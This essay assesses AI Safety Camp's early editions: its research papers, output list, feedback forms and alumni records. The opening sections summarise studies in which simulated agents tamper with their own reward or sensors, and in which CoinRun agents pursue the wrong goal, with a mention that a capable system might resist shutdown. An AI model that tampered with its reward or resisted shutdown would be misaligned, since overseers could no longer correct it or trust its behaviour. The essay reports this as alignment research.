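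They did most of the work at the third camp, which they placed in Ávila, a city north-west of Madrid. Their starting point was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI exists outside its environment. It sends actions in and gets observations and rewards back, and it cannot touch its own parts. Real machines are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, so the team moved the agent's parts into the environment one by one and asked which of them the agent would gain by changing. They found six candidates:

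- the reward signal, meaning the number that arrives at each step;
- the reward function, the rule that produces the number;
- the observation, or what the sensors report;
- the observation function, which turns the state of the world into a report;
- the agent's belief about the state of the world;
- the rule by which it updates that belief.

Whether the robot gains by faking its observations depends on how its reward is calculated. It gains nothing if the reward depends directly on the true state of the room. In practice, though, a robot can only be rewarded for what it observes, so it could get more reward by not looking at the dirt. An earlier proposal was to reward the robot for what it believes about the room, since looking away would not make it believe the dirt was gone. Majha and colleagues pointed out that the robot might then gain by editing its beliefs.

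They tested four of the six candidates, all except the two involving beliefs, on AIXIjs, a program that runs an approximate version of AIXI on small grids. They reran an existing demonstration and added three of their own. In each, stepping on a special blue tile altered one of the agent's parts so that rewards became as large as possible. In the existing demonstration, the new reward was about 10<sup>16</sup>. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed it.

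These simulations add little to the argument, and the list of candidates is more useful. An agent built to maximise a number will choose a larger number when one is available, and the team wrote that wireheading is "almost by definition" the sensible choice for such an agent. The simulated agent also did not have to work out how to alter its own code, because the tile altered it.

The team also offered a formal definition, which compares the policies open to an agent that can change only the outside world with those open to an agent that can also change its own parts. If the two sets differ in every environment where tampering is a real option, the agent counts as vulnerable to wireheading. The team acknowledged that this definition would sometimes misclassify an agent that had merely improved its own sensors.

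*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) later used similar cause-and-effect diagrams to derive design principles that remove an agent's reason to tamper. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extended the question to language models and classified wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. Majha and colleagues had instead treated self-tampering and exploiting a badly specified reward as separate problems. They conjectured that an agent's goals could diverge from its designer's only in these two ways. Two years later, another camp project produced agents that pursued the wrong goal without doing either.

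### Goal misgeneralization

That project began at the 2021 camp, and its paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a correct reward, then changed one detail of their environment. The agents still acted skilfully but pursued a different goal.

Their main example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. A single coin lies at the far right. Collecting it gives the only reward in the game and ends the level.

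Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the team changed only the coin's position, moving it to a random place that the character could reach.

The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally went straight past the coin. This happened consistently when the team repeated the training from different random starting points. The agents had kept their skill but used it to reach the wrong place. The team called this *goal misgeneralization* to distinguish it from an ordinary loss of ability, in which the agents would have got stuck or died in the new levels.

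#### What the agents had learned

An agent that learned to "go to the end" might have learned one of several things, such as to move right or to look for the wall that had always been next to the coin. To find out which, the team replaced the final wall with one the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right.

The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. In the wall experiment, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the actor moved on from there. The team also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore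 learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although reaching a coin had been the only source of reward.

The coin may have had some effect on the agents' behavior. A character running to the end of a level will sometimes bump into the coin by accident, so the team calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The real agents missed it less often. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the agent generally "ignores the coin completely", which seems slightly too strong.

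#### Was the goal clear in the first place?

In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" always earned the same reward, so the agents had no way to learn which one the designer meant. A sceptic could argue that they had therefore done nothing wrong, and the team largely agreed. They wrote that when the training data fits several goals equally well, the outcome depends on which goal the learning method favours, and this may not be the intended one. This remains a problem for designers, who cannot check a complicated training environment for every such coincidence.

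Two other experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training. In one, the agent was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the team later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

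The other experiment used a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while keys earn nothing by themselves. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. At test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

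Another maze experiment gives weaker evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The agent had evidently learned to follow colour more than shape. The team noted that whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

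#### A definition of acting towards a goal

The conference version also has a formal test for telling goal misgeneralization from incompetence. The test calculates how probable an agent's path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it without any goal. If the path earns little reward but looks more like the work of a goal-directed agent, the policy counts as having misgeneralized.

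On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The team built both kinds of path with hand-written rules, so the exercise shows that the test sorts clear cases correctly. The exercise did not classify the CoinRun agents, and the team noted that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

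#### How far the result reaches

The experiments show that an agent trained successfully with a correct reward can still fail to pursue the intended goal in new circumstances. One clear case is enough to establish this, and the team produced several. Because the team altered the games to cause the failure, the results give no estimate of how often it would occur in systems that were not designed to produce it.

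The CoinRun results do not show that the agents had a goal in the way a person does, with a picture of what they wanted and a plan for getting it. Langosco and colleagues defined a goal by how the agent behaves, so a simple habit of moving right meets the definition. Some researchers worry about *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that runs its own internal search for ways to reach an objective, but Langosco and colleagues stated that their work did not demonstrate this. They did argue, based on other work rather than on CoinRun, that the same failure in a far more capable system could be catastrophic because such a system might resist being shut down.

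The failure was easy to repair once the team knew the cause. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more variety helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and got the same failure. They also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) presented an algorithm, ACE, that learned to go for the coin without any reward in the altered levels, although it could keep learning in them.

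All of these repairs require knowledge or access that a designer may not have. A designer has to notice that the coin and its position go together before deciding to vary the position. ACE needs access to the new circumstances before it can adapt to them. Neither approach predicts which substitute goal an agent is likely to learn from a given kind of training, a question that Langosco and colleagues left for future research.

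### A survey of researchers

At the 2020 camp, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about scenarios in which AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They wrote a public post about the survey but shared the full results only privately, with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, because they were concerned about how the results might look to the public.

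A survey of this kind can show which dangers people in the field take seriously and where they disagree, which helps others choose what to work on. The respondents have no past catastrophes of this sort to learn from, so their answers can't establish which scenario is most likely. Keeping the full results private also made them harder for outsiders to use or criticise.

### Less finished projects

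Most teams did not produce anything as complete as the CoinRun paper. Of the other five teams in 2021, one tried to divide neural networks into groups of neurons with separate functions, hoping each group would be easier to understand than the whole network. The team tested several ways of measuring which neurons belong together, but wrote in the camp's report that it ran out of time before it could combine the pieces. Another team studied whether a public reputation system would lead agents to cooperate when they share a limited resource, such as a fishery. Each agent does better by taking more, but all suffer when the resource runs out. The team's summary gave no result.

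The remaining three had early results. One team worked on agents with several objectives and made them weigh a loss on any one objective more heavily than a gain. In a test called BreakableBottles, one version of this rule did better than the leading existing method across a range of penalties. Another team built an agent that judges each action by a pessimistic estimate of its value and asks a safe mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. On a small grid bordered by cliffs, the agent gradually stopped asking for help, outperformed a mentor that made random but safe moves, and never fell off. The team had not yet got the agent working in more complex environments.

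The last team wanted to see what individual neurons in a game-playing agent respond to. Researchers can do this for an image classifier by adjusting a picture until a chosen neuron reacts strongly. But an agent's actions change what it sees next, and researchers can't trace that effect backwards through an ordinary game. The team made the tracing possible by training a neural network to imitate the game, and tried the method on an agent that played CoinRun. The team could generate sequences of play that strongly activated chosen neurons, but the images were too coarse. Many neurons also responded to different things in different situations, so the team began looking at combinations of neurons instead.

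## The organisers' list of papers, software and posts

The organisers of AI Safety Camp keep a public spreadsheet of the teams' outputs from AISC1 to AISC9. AI Safety Camp published the outputs of the tenth edition in a separate post.

Each row lists one paper, piece of software or blog post, with columns for the edition, team, participants, format, title, link and comments. At the top, the organisers ask readers to add missing work or leave a comment about it, so the list depends partly on former participants reporting what they did. The list is a working document. One comment gives a judgement as Ellen's opinion, another is a reminder to add a link "if published", and one list of authors ends with "others?".

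The list can omit work that nobody reports. AI Safety Camp's December 2023 funding appeal included a list of follow-on grants, and Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in 2022, noticed that his team's grant was missing. Ellen then added the $125,000 grant.

### What the list contains

The five early editions have 29 rows.

| Edition | Papers | Software | Posts and videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
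| AISC2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| AISC3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| AISC4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AISC5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 16 | 29 |

More than half the rows in the organisers' list are posts, including every row for the 2020 camp. The Prague camp has the most rows, but it also had the most teams.

Rows in the list represent different amounts of work. The project on goal misgeneralization, which trained the CoinRun agents, has three rows: one for the paper, one for a pair of posts the team published together, and one for a video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. The video publicizes the team's research rather than adding to it. A 2020 team that studied what it means for a system to be directed at a goal has two rows, each for a whole series of posts.

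### Errors in the list

At least two entries are under the wrong edition. A five-person team that tried to extract human preferences from trained agents has a post listed under AISC4 (2020) and software under AISC5 (2021), with the same five names on both. The software almost certainly belongs to 2020, because AI Safety Camp's report on the 2021 edition describes all six of that year's teams and this one is not among them.

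The other misplaced entry is a journal paper, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022). The organisers listed it under AISC7, but it came from the 2021 team that worked on agents with several objectives. In the camp's 2021 report, that team described its "soft maximin" approach and said it planned to submit the work to a special issue of the journal that later published the paper.

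After moving both entries and removing the video, the early editions still have 29 rows, now made up of six papers, eight pieces of software and 15 posts. AISC4 has six rows instead of five, and AISC5 has seven instead of eight. The extra paper is the most important change because the early editions had so few papers.

A third error affects only the later editions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) appears twice under AISC9, so a simple count of the papers will include it twice.

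### The organisers' own discounts

Several notes in the comments column reduce the camp's credit for a post. Justin Shovelain, who wrote a post with Michael Aird on how to improve the future by influencing powerful actors, estimated that about a quarter of the work on it took place as part of the first camp. The only listed output of one team in Prague is a post on human values by Jan Kulveit, one of the organisers there. The comment says the post probably owed little to the camp because Kulveit was busy with other things during the ten days, but Kulveit wrote that part of it came from the team's efforts.

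The third note is about Adam Shimi, a member of the 2020 team on goal-directedness. He was already focused on the subject when he applied, and Ellen thought he would probably have written about as many posts without the camp.

Shovelain's quarter is a share of the work, whereas Ellen's remark about Shimi is a guess about what he would have written without the camp. Someone might do three quarters of the work on a post after the camp but never have started it without the camp. Shimi might have written just as much alone, but the other three members of his team might not have, and two of them kept working with him after the camp ended.

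These notes are fairly believable because the organisers had an incentive to claim more credit. But they wrote notes for only a few rows. A blank comment may mean that the work came entirely from the camp, or that nobody asked how much of it did.

None of the papers has a note of this kind, although it would help with at least one. The spreadsheet names Lauro Langosco among the participants behind the goal misgeneralization paper, and he is its first author, but the camp's 2021 report lists the team as Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Langosco as an external collaborator. The best-known paper on the list therefore owes a good deal to someone who was not a participant. It is still a product of the camp, since the collaboration was part of a camp project, but it is weaker evidence of what the camp's newcomers could do.

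### How long papers took to appear

*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019), by Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, is one of the two papers from Prague. It discusses how policymaking works and what this means for reducing risks from AI. The table shows when each of the six papers appeared.

| Paper | Camp ended | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* | April 2018 | Public in December 2020, NeurIPS conference in 2021 |
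| *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* | October 2018 | Journal, 2019 |
| *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* | October 2018 | Workshop, 2019 |
| *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* | May 2019 | Workshop poster, 2019 |
| *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | May 2021 | Public in 2021, ICML conference in 2022 |
| *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* | May 2021 | Journal, 2022 |

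The Newcomb paper reached NeurIPS more than three and a half years after the team left Las Palmas. A count at the end of 2019 would have included three papers, none of them from the first camp. The two papers that went on to major conferences were slow to get there, so an early count would have missed the camp's strongest results in particular.

A long delay also makes it harder to tell how much of the work on a paper was done at the camp. The Newcomb paper became public more than two and a half years after the camp, so the team probably did most of the work after leaving Las Palmas. The camp may still have been essential, because the team formed and chose its question there.

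The organisers hoped the first camp would produce at least three promising draft papers. The spreadsheet lists only one paper from that camp, but they may still have met the target, since a promising draft might never be published.

### Teams with nothing listed

The total of 29 outputs does not show how many teams produced none, so the next table compares the number of teams in each edition with the number that have at least one listed output. It puts the preference-extraction software under 2020 and uses the corrected total of six teams for 2021.

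| Edition | Teams | Teams with a listed output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| AISC2 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| AISC3 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| AISC4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| AISC5 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 61% |

This count excludes Shovelain's post because the organisers marked it as personal and did not attach it to a team. Excluding Kulveit's post as well would lower the Prague figure to seven of ten and the total to 21 of 36, or 58%.

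About three in five teams have at least one output, and one in six has a paper. These rates are hard to judge without a comparable program. The bar was not high, since a blog post or a code repository was enough. But these were mostly part-time projects by people new to the field, and many research projects by experienced people also produce nothing.

A later camp, in 2023, did about as well. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) lists fourteen teams. (Remmelt Ellen posts under his first name.) Ten of those teams have a listed output, though one is an unfinished draft.

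A team that is missing from the list did not necessarily fail. The 2021 teams that worked on neural-network modules and on a game-playing agent's neurons have no entry, but both planned to continue after the camp. A team from the first camp that worked on bounded rationality is also missing, but it received $30,000 afterwards, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for funding projects.

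The shares also don't match the organisers' own view of which camps went well. In the discussion of a later appeal by AI Safety Camp, Ellen called the third and fourth camps the lowest in quality. He blamed his own burnout for the third and the sudden move online for the fourth. The third camp has a low share of teams with outputs, but the first camp's share is lower, and the fourth's is above the average for all five.

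### Quality

A count gives a NeurIPS paper and a half-finished repository the same weight, though the venues in the spreadsheet help a little in telling outputs apart. The Newcomb paper received a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, which goes to a small share of accepted papers. The spreadsheet and dblp, a computer science bibliography, both list the wireheading paper as a poster at a 2019 workshop on AI safety. Workshops are usually less selective than conferences and often accept work in progress.

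Posts and software have no publication venue to judge them by, so the organisers recorded who noticed them. Krakovna included the side-effects software in her list of AI safety resources, and Rohin Shah summarised the 2021 posts on goal misgeneralization in his newsletter on alignment research. These comments are useful but one-sided, because the organisers had little reason to record that nobody had responded. One of the few disappointments they recorded was that a Prague team had reached the final round for a grant but not received it.

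### The 2024 dispute over papers

In January 2024 the camp was nearly out of money. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) asked for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa replied with reasons why funders might have been right to decline. One was that all but two of the papers listed on the Manifund page dated from 2021 or earlier. The two later papers had appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and at a NeurIPS workshop. He thought this was a poor rate for a program whose latest edition had 52 participants, since the 2022 and 2023 groups had both had time to publish.

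Kwa was criticising the later camps, which he thought fell short of the standard set by the early ones. He had heard from colleagues that the program "used to be good".

The Manifund page listed six papers but left out the 2019 wireheading paper and one from the 2023 camp about neural networks that solve mazes. The journal paper that Kwa counted as recent, on soft maximin, came from the 2021 team. Six of the eight papers came from teams that attended AISC1 to AISC5, which had 121 participants, and two came from teams in the next three editions, which had about 130. By this count, the drop was steeper than Kwa thought.

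Eight papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. If each paper had been equally likely to come from any participant, six or more would have come from the early editions about one time in eight. The early teams also had more time to publish. If a project from early 2023 took as long to publish as the Newcomb paper, it would reach a conference in late 2026. The ninth edition, which was running during the argument, later added four papers and a draft to the spreadsheet.

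A 2022 participant who commented as Laplace read the same record differently. He thought the publication rate had always been low and had not dropped much. He also thought it was a poor measure of the program, because alumni of every period praised the camp. He had given the camp €5,000, so he was not neutral. If papers don't indicate how good a camp was, the six early papers are also no evidence that the first five camps were good.

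Ellen answered that the camp existed to let newcomers learn by doing and test their fit for research. He wrote that the organisers had not tried to maximise publications, though some had come out anyway. He would use papers only as a rough check, alongside grants and jobs, and he wanted people to look at posts too.

This description is reasonable for the camp in 2024, but it does not fit 2018, when the organisers' plan put research output first. Papers are a fairer measure of the first camp, whose founders chose that standard, than of later editions, when the organisers had stopped aiming at papers.

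Kwa disagreed that publication was beside the point. He answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum quality. He was also one of the few in the discussion who tried to assess any of the camp's outputs. He assessed a 2023 post on a way to stop AI systems from optimising too hard, and judged it slightly worse than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks. He estimated that the camp team had spent 24. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and pointed out that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. Readers can't see that learning in the post, though according to Ellen it was the camp's main purpose.

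Linsefors also noted that the list covers only what came directly out of camp projects. She said many alumni had published more elsewhere, citing Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in 2022 and had a page of publications on Google Scholar. Kwa had proposed counting what recent alumni later produced, because he thought a few people do most of the valuable research. Linsefors agreed that this was worth trying but said it would take much more work. She was also unsure how far the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp. Kwa later edited his criticism to link to her reply.

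## What participants reported at the end of a camp

At all five early editions, the organisers used a feedback form to ask participants what they had learned and what they thought of the camp. The two forms from 2018 are the best documented. Linsefors and her co-organisers reported some results from Las Palmas about a month after the camp, and AI Safety Camp published nearly all the answers from Prague.

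### Las Palmas

According to AI Safety Camp's statistics, all 20 participants in Las Palmas returned a form on the day they left. A few must have skipped questions, because some of the average scores, such as 3.59 for preparation, are not multiples of 0.05, as the average of 20 whole-number answers would be.

The camp as a whole scored 4.75 out of 5, and the days of research in Las Palmas scored 4.5. The food got the lowest rating, 3.3.

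At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. Together they were about half of the participants. Linsefors and her co-organisers pointed out that many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before the camp. This is a fair explanation for why few plans changed, and it also means the camp had few people whose plans it could change.

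The figure of eight is harder to interpret, because motivation and confidence are different things and a person can leave a camp more confident without being any better at research. The organisers also gave no figure for people who left less motivated. Someone who finds out in ten days that research doesn't suit them may have saved themselves years, but wouldn't be counted among those who changed their plans towards AI safety or became more motivated.

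### Prague

The published summary of the Prague form has no edition number, but it is clearly from AISC2. One question asks about Loutí, and the number of forms (21) and their averages match the camp's statistics for that edition, apart from a rounding difference. Participants scored most things from 1 to 5 and added comments. The table shows how many people chose each score.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
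|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camp as a whole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 4.76 |
| Would recommend it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4.71 |
| Dividing people into teams | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.62 |
| Research sprint (the ten days together) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4.48 |
| Own team | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4.43 |
| Participants in general | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.43 |
| Team formation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3.95 |
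| Preparation phase | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Topic generation | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3.19 |

Participants rated the ten-day sprint in Loutí higher than the weeks of preparation before it. Nineteen of the 21 gave the sprint a 4 or 5, but only nine rated the preparation that highly. Ten said the preparation was not intense enough, and two said it was too intense.

Participants' comments explain much of this. One admitted preparing less than they should have and supposed that everyone else had too. Another found it hard to do mathematics over the internet. Teams without a leader could also lose momentum. Meeting in person fixed some of these problems. One participant thought the sprint had diminishing returns after three days but still called being in the same place "vital for getting on the same page".

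Not all participants wanted more supervision. One liked feeling independent. Another thought that for most teams, more involvement would have been a poor use of the organisers' time, though the participant's own team would have benefited from it.

#### Inactive teammates

Meeting in person did not solve the problem of teammates who had stopped working. One participant had a teammate who contributed little and was often distracted or absent. Another had a teammate who abandoned the project, but the two kept seeing each other because they shared a room. In a third account, one member never arrived and another lost interest in the topic. The answers are anonymous, so some of these accounts may be about the same person, and the number of teams with this problem is unknown.

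Judging by the scores, it seems to have affected a minority. Participants gave their own team and the participants in general the same average score, 4.43, but the scores for their own team were more extreme. Fourteen people gave their team a 5, and four gave it a 2 or 3. A participant's experience probably depended a lot on which team they were in.

Vague research questions may have made this worse. People can more easily drift away from a team that is reading around an interesting area than from one where a particular person has to run a specific experiment by a set date. A clear question would also have made the work easier to divide.

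The lack of senior researchers mattered in a similar way. Some participants had wanted more help from them, and one, who really liked their team, wrote that its members "did not criticize each other's work enough". Teammates who have just met and have to live together for ten days may be reluctant to give the criticism that a supervisor normally would.

#### The sprint itself

The average for the sprint was high, but participants' experiences differed widely. When the organisers asked how many days it took for returns to start diminishing, the answers ranged from two days to never. One participant called the sprint one of the most productive ten days of their life, and another wanted to leave after seven days. One thought their team had not worked very hard, perhaps because the surroundings were too relaxing. Two felt bad or guilty because other teams seemed to be doing better.

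Participants reported that their best moments included proving a theorem, learning to use a debugger and looking at the stars. One team hugged when its saliency maps, pictures of what a neural network responds to, finally appeared on the screen. These reports are believable signs that people learned things and had a good time, but they are little help in judging whether the theorem was important.

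### The later forms

For the editions from 2019 to 2021, AI Safety Camp's statistics give average scores without the distributions or most of the comments.

| Edition | Participants who answered | Camp as a whole | Would recommend | Preparation | Topic generation | Team formation | Mentors and feedback | Own productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 20 of 20 | 4.75 | Not given | 3.59 | 4.17 | 3.39 | Not given | Not given |
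| AISC2 | 21 of 27 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 3.33 | 3.19 | 3.95 | Not given | Not given |
| AISC3 | 25 of 28 | 4.46 | 4.58 | 3.85 | 3.92 | 4.27 | Not given | Not given |
| AISC4 | 19 of 24 | 3.83 | 8.44 out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.11 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 3.33 |
| AISC5 | 18 of 22, plus one outside collaborator | 4.16 | 8.21 out of 10 | Not given | 4.06 | 4.22 | 3.58 | 3.32 |

The drop in 2020 is hard to interpret because the organisers changed some questions that year. They asked how satisfied people were with the camp instead of how they felt about it, and a person can feel warmly about a camp without being fully satisfied. They also moved the recommendation question to a ten-point scale and doubled the Madrid score for comparison. Doubling slightly exaggerates the fall, because the lowest answer on the old scale then counts as 2 out of 10.

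The scores partly agree with Ellen's view that the third and fourth camps were the lowest in quality. Madrid had the lowest overall score of the three camps that used the old question, and the 2020 camp scored below the 2021 camp on the new question. But people were slightly less likely to recommend the 2021 camp than the 2020 camp. Ellen gave his opinion years later and had presumably seen the forms, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

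Preparation, topic generation and team formation had been the weak parts of the Prague camp. Their scores all rose in Madrid, but the overall score fell. The differences are small, though. With 25 forms, one person answering 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.16.

Participants in both online editions were clearly less satisfied with their own productivity than with the camp as a whole. Asking about the two separately is useful because an organiser who sees only the overall score might assume that satisfied participants also got a lot done.

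The organisers also kept notes on participants who seemed more advanced, such as people who had already published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. At the Madrid camp, their opinions were mixed, and an experienced researcher who had also worked as an organiser concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable". In 2020 there were apparently four such participants. Two were really happy with their teams, and two guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than what they would have done otherwise. The notes record no clear answer from the others. These guesses are closer to counterfactual impact than any of the published scores, but they come from very few people.

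### What the forms are good for

A form like this is most useful for finding the parts of a camp that don't work, because participants know whether their team had a clear question and whether anyone answered their emails, and they have little reason to invent complaints about either. In 2020 and 2021, participants gave mediocre scores when asked about mentors and feedback. In 2022, when mentors proposed the projects, the score rose to 4.11. The rise is consistent with the new format having helped, though only 19 of 45 participants answered that year.

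The overall score is much less useful. Between Las Palmas and Prague, the score for food rose from 3.3 to 4.62, accommodation rose from 3.7 to 4.67, and topic generation fell by almost a point, but the score for the camp as a whole changed by only 0.01. One reason is a ceiling effect, since 16 of 21 people in Prague gave the camp the top score, which left little room to show improvement. Also, all seven people who gave topic generation a 1 or 2 still gave the camp a 4 or 5, even though the choice of topic determined what they would work on for the next two months.

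Goodwill is another likely reason. Many of the comments from Prague thank the volunteers who ran the camp, and one person wrote "Love you guys". Participants who felt this way would have found it hard to give a low rating. The organisers also read the answers themselves, and not all names had been removed, since one respondent told them whom to talk to for the full story about a team.

Despite their goodwill, participants were blunt in their specific complaints. They complained about the flies and a roommate who screamed at night, and one described a couple of fellow participants as "crackpots". The published version may be milder than the original, because it omits some answers about difficult participants and rewords others in a more neutral tone to protect people's privacy. The specific complaints therefore deserve more trust than the high overall scores.

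In at least one edition, some respondents were probably organisers. Seven of the Madrid participants were also organisers, and if all seven were among the 28 who attended, at least four of the 25 forms came from people rating their own event.

The end-of-camp feedback mostly excludes dropouts. Ten of the people accepted for Prague never came, and anyone who gave up during the preparation phase would not have been in Loutí to give feedback. Many of the ten probably had ordinary reasons, such as exams or a new job. But anyone who left because their team had stalled had the most reason to rate the preparation phase poorly, so its score of 3.33 is more likely to be too high than too low.

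#### Too early for the main questions

About eight Prague participants said that at another camp within six months they would prefer a new project with a new team, and some of the others wanted to finish the one they had. Both answers suggest enthusiasm, but we can't tell from them whether anyone was still doing research a year later. At the end of a camp, participants can't yet know whether it changed their career, and people often abandon plans they make at the end of an exciting week.

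Newcomers are also poorly placed to judge the quality of their research. One Prague participant predicted that a team would leave with "presentable, but not publishable results". Two of the ten teams later published papers. The participant may have been right about the results on the last day, but an end-of-camp form can't show what a team will do with its draft afterwards.

When AI Safety Camp later commissioned Arb Research to assess its impact, only 24 past participants, or about 10%, responded to the evaluators' survey. The evaluators did not trust the survey alone, so they also looked up participants' careers independently. The camp's own forms reached at least three quarters of participants at each early edition, but they were collected before anyone could know what careers would follow.

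### Did the first camp meet its criteria?

The first camp's career criterion was that three participants would have funding or a research role within a year. The organisers announced that the camp had already met it, but they did not name the three people.

The announcement is probably based on one grant. The only funding that Linsefors and her co-organisers listed among the results was $30,000 for the team working on bounded rationality, which is decision-making with limited time or computing power. The money came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also funded independent work. Teams averaged four members, so one shared grant could meet a target of three people.

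They could also have counted research roles. But if that count included people like McGrath, who had already arranged an internship, the camp could have met much of its target before participants arrived on Gran Canaria.

*Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) gave general terms for such grants of about $10,000 for a month of full-time work. At that rate, the team's $30,000 grant would pay one person for three months or three people for one month each. Either would count as funding, since the criterion set no minimum length.

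The grant is still better evidence than the feedback forms. Christiano knew the field and was spending money on work he expected to be useful. He asked applicants for evidence that they could do good research, which newcomers can produce through a camp project. But an application could be as short as a paragraph, and he wrote that his decisions would not be accountable to anyone else. He had already given three individuals $10,000 or $20,000 each, so a member of the team might have received money from him without the camp, though probably not for the same project.

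The camp probably met the literal criterion within the year. The funded team may have had only two members, but Linsefors, who had worked in another team, was one of MIRI's participants at the workshop for research interns that August. This is weak evidence that the camp had an effect, because these people were already trying to enter the field.

The camp most likely missed the other criterion, three promising draft papers. The organisers wrote in 2018 that it was too soon to tell but that success looked plausible, with one paper in preparation and one team funded. Only the paper counts towards the three. It became the paper on Newcomblike environments, which is still the only one from the first camp in AI Safety Camp's list of outputs. To reach three, the teams would have had to write two more drafts that researchers found promising but that never became listed papers. This is possible,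 but there is no sign that it happened.

A reader nevertheless congratulated the organisers on exceeding their goals. One of the organisers replied that they should perhaps have put this in the summary.

One participant in Prague told the organisers that the camp's objective was right but that teams should make a more enforceable commitment to publish something soon afterwards.

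## Tracking alumni into jobs, grants and new organisations

Besides collecting feedback forms, the organisers compiled a list of positions that alumni had taken after the camp. In the winter of 2024–25, on a page raising money for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp used the list to report that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. It also credited camp projects with $1.4 million in grants.

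Outsiders can check figures for jobs, grants and new organisations more easily than they can check whether participants left more motivated. The totals of 10 organisations and $1.4 million in grants match the itemised entries behind them, but the total of 43 jobs does not. Most of the grant money went to projects from editions after 2021.

### How the organisers kept track

The fundraising pages don't explain how the organisers compiled the list, but their replies to commenters suggest that alumni supplied a good deal of the information. Ariel Gil, who took part in 2023, commented that his current work at AI Standards Lab, which contributes to European technical standards for AI, had begun as a camp project. Ellen replied that he would add this to a list of "impact anecdotes" and quote it on the page. Ellen had earlier thanked another alumnus for a comment about the lab's origins, posted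 under the appeal for the tenth edition, because he hadn't been sure how much the lab owed to the camp.

In the discussion of the December 2023 appeal, Ellen also wrote that going through alumni's LinkedIn profiles to update the camp's records was on his to-do list. A year later, the list of alumni positions had ten more entries, so he may well have done this, but the later appeal doesn't mention a search.

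AI Safety Camp acknowledged that it had "not done a comprehensive survey" for the earlier list and called the entries "just the positions we know about".

The camp's statistics, which both appeals link to, include figures for each edition, but the published list of positions doesn't. It gives each organisation's name or initials and the number of alumni in each kind of post, without naming the alumni or giving dates, so anyone checking an entry has to guess whom it refers to.

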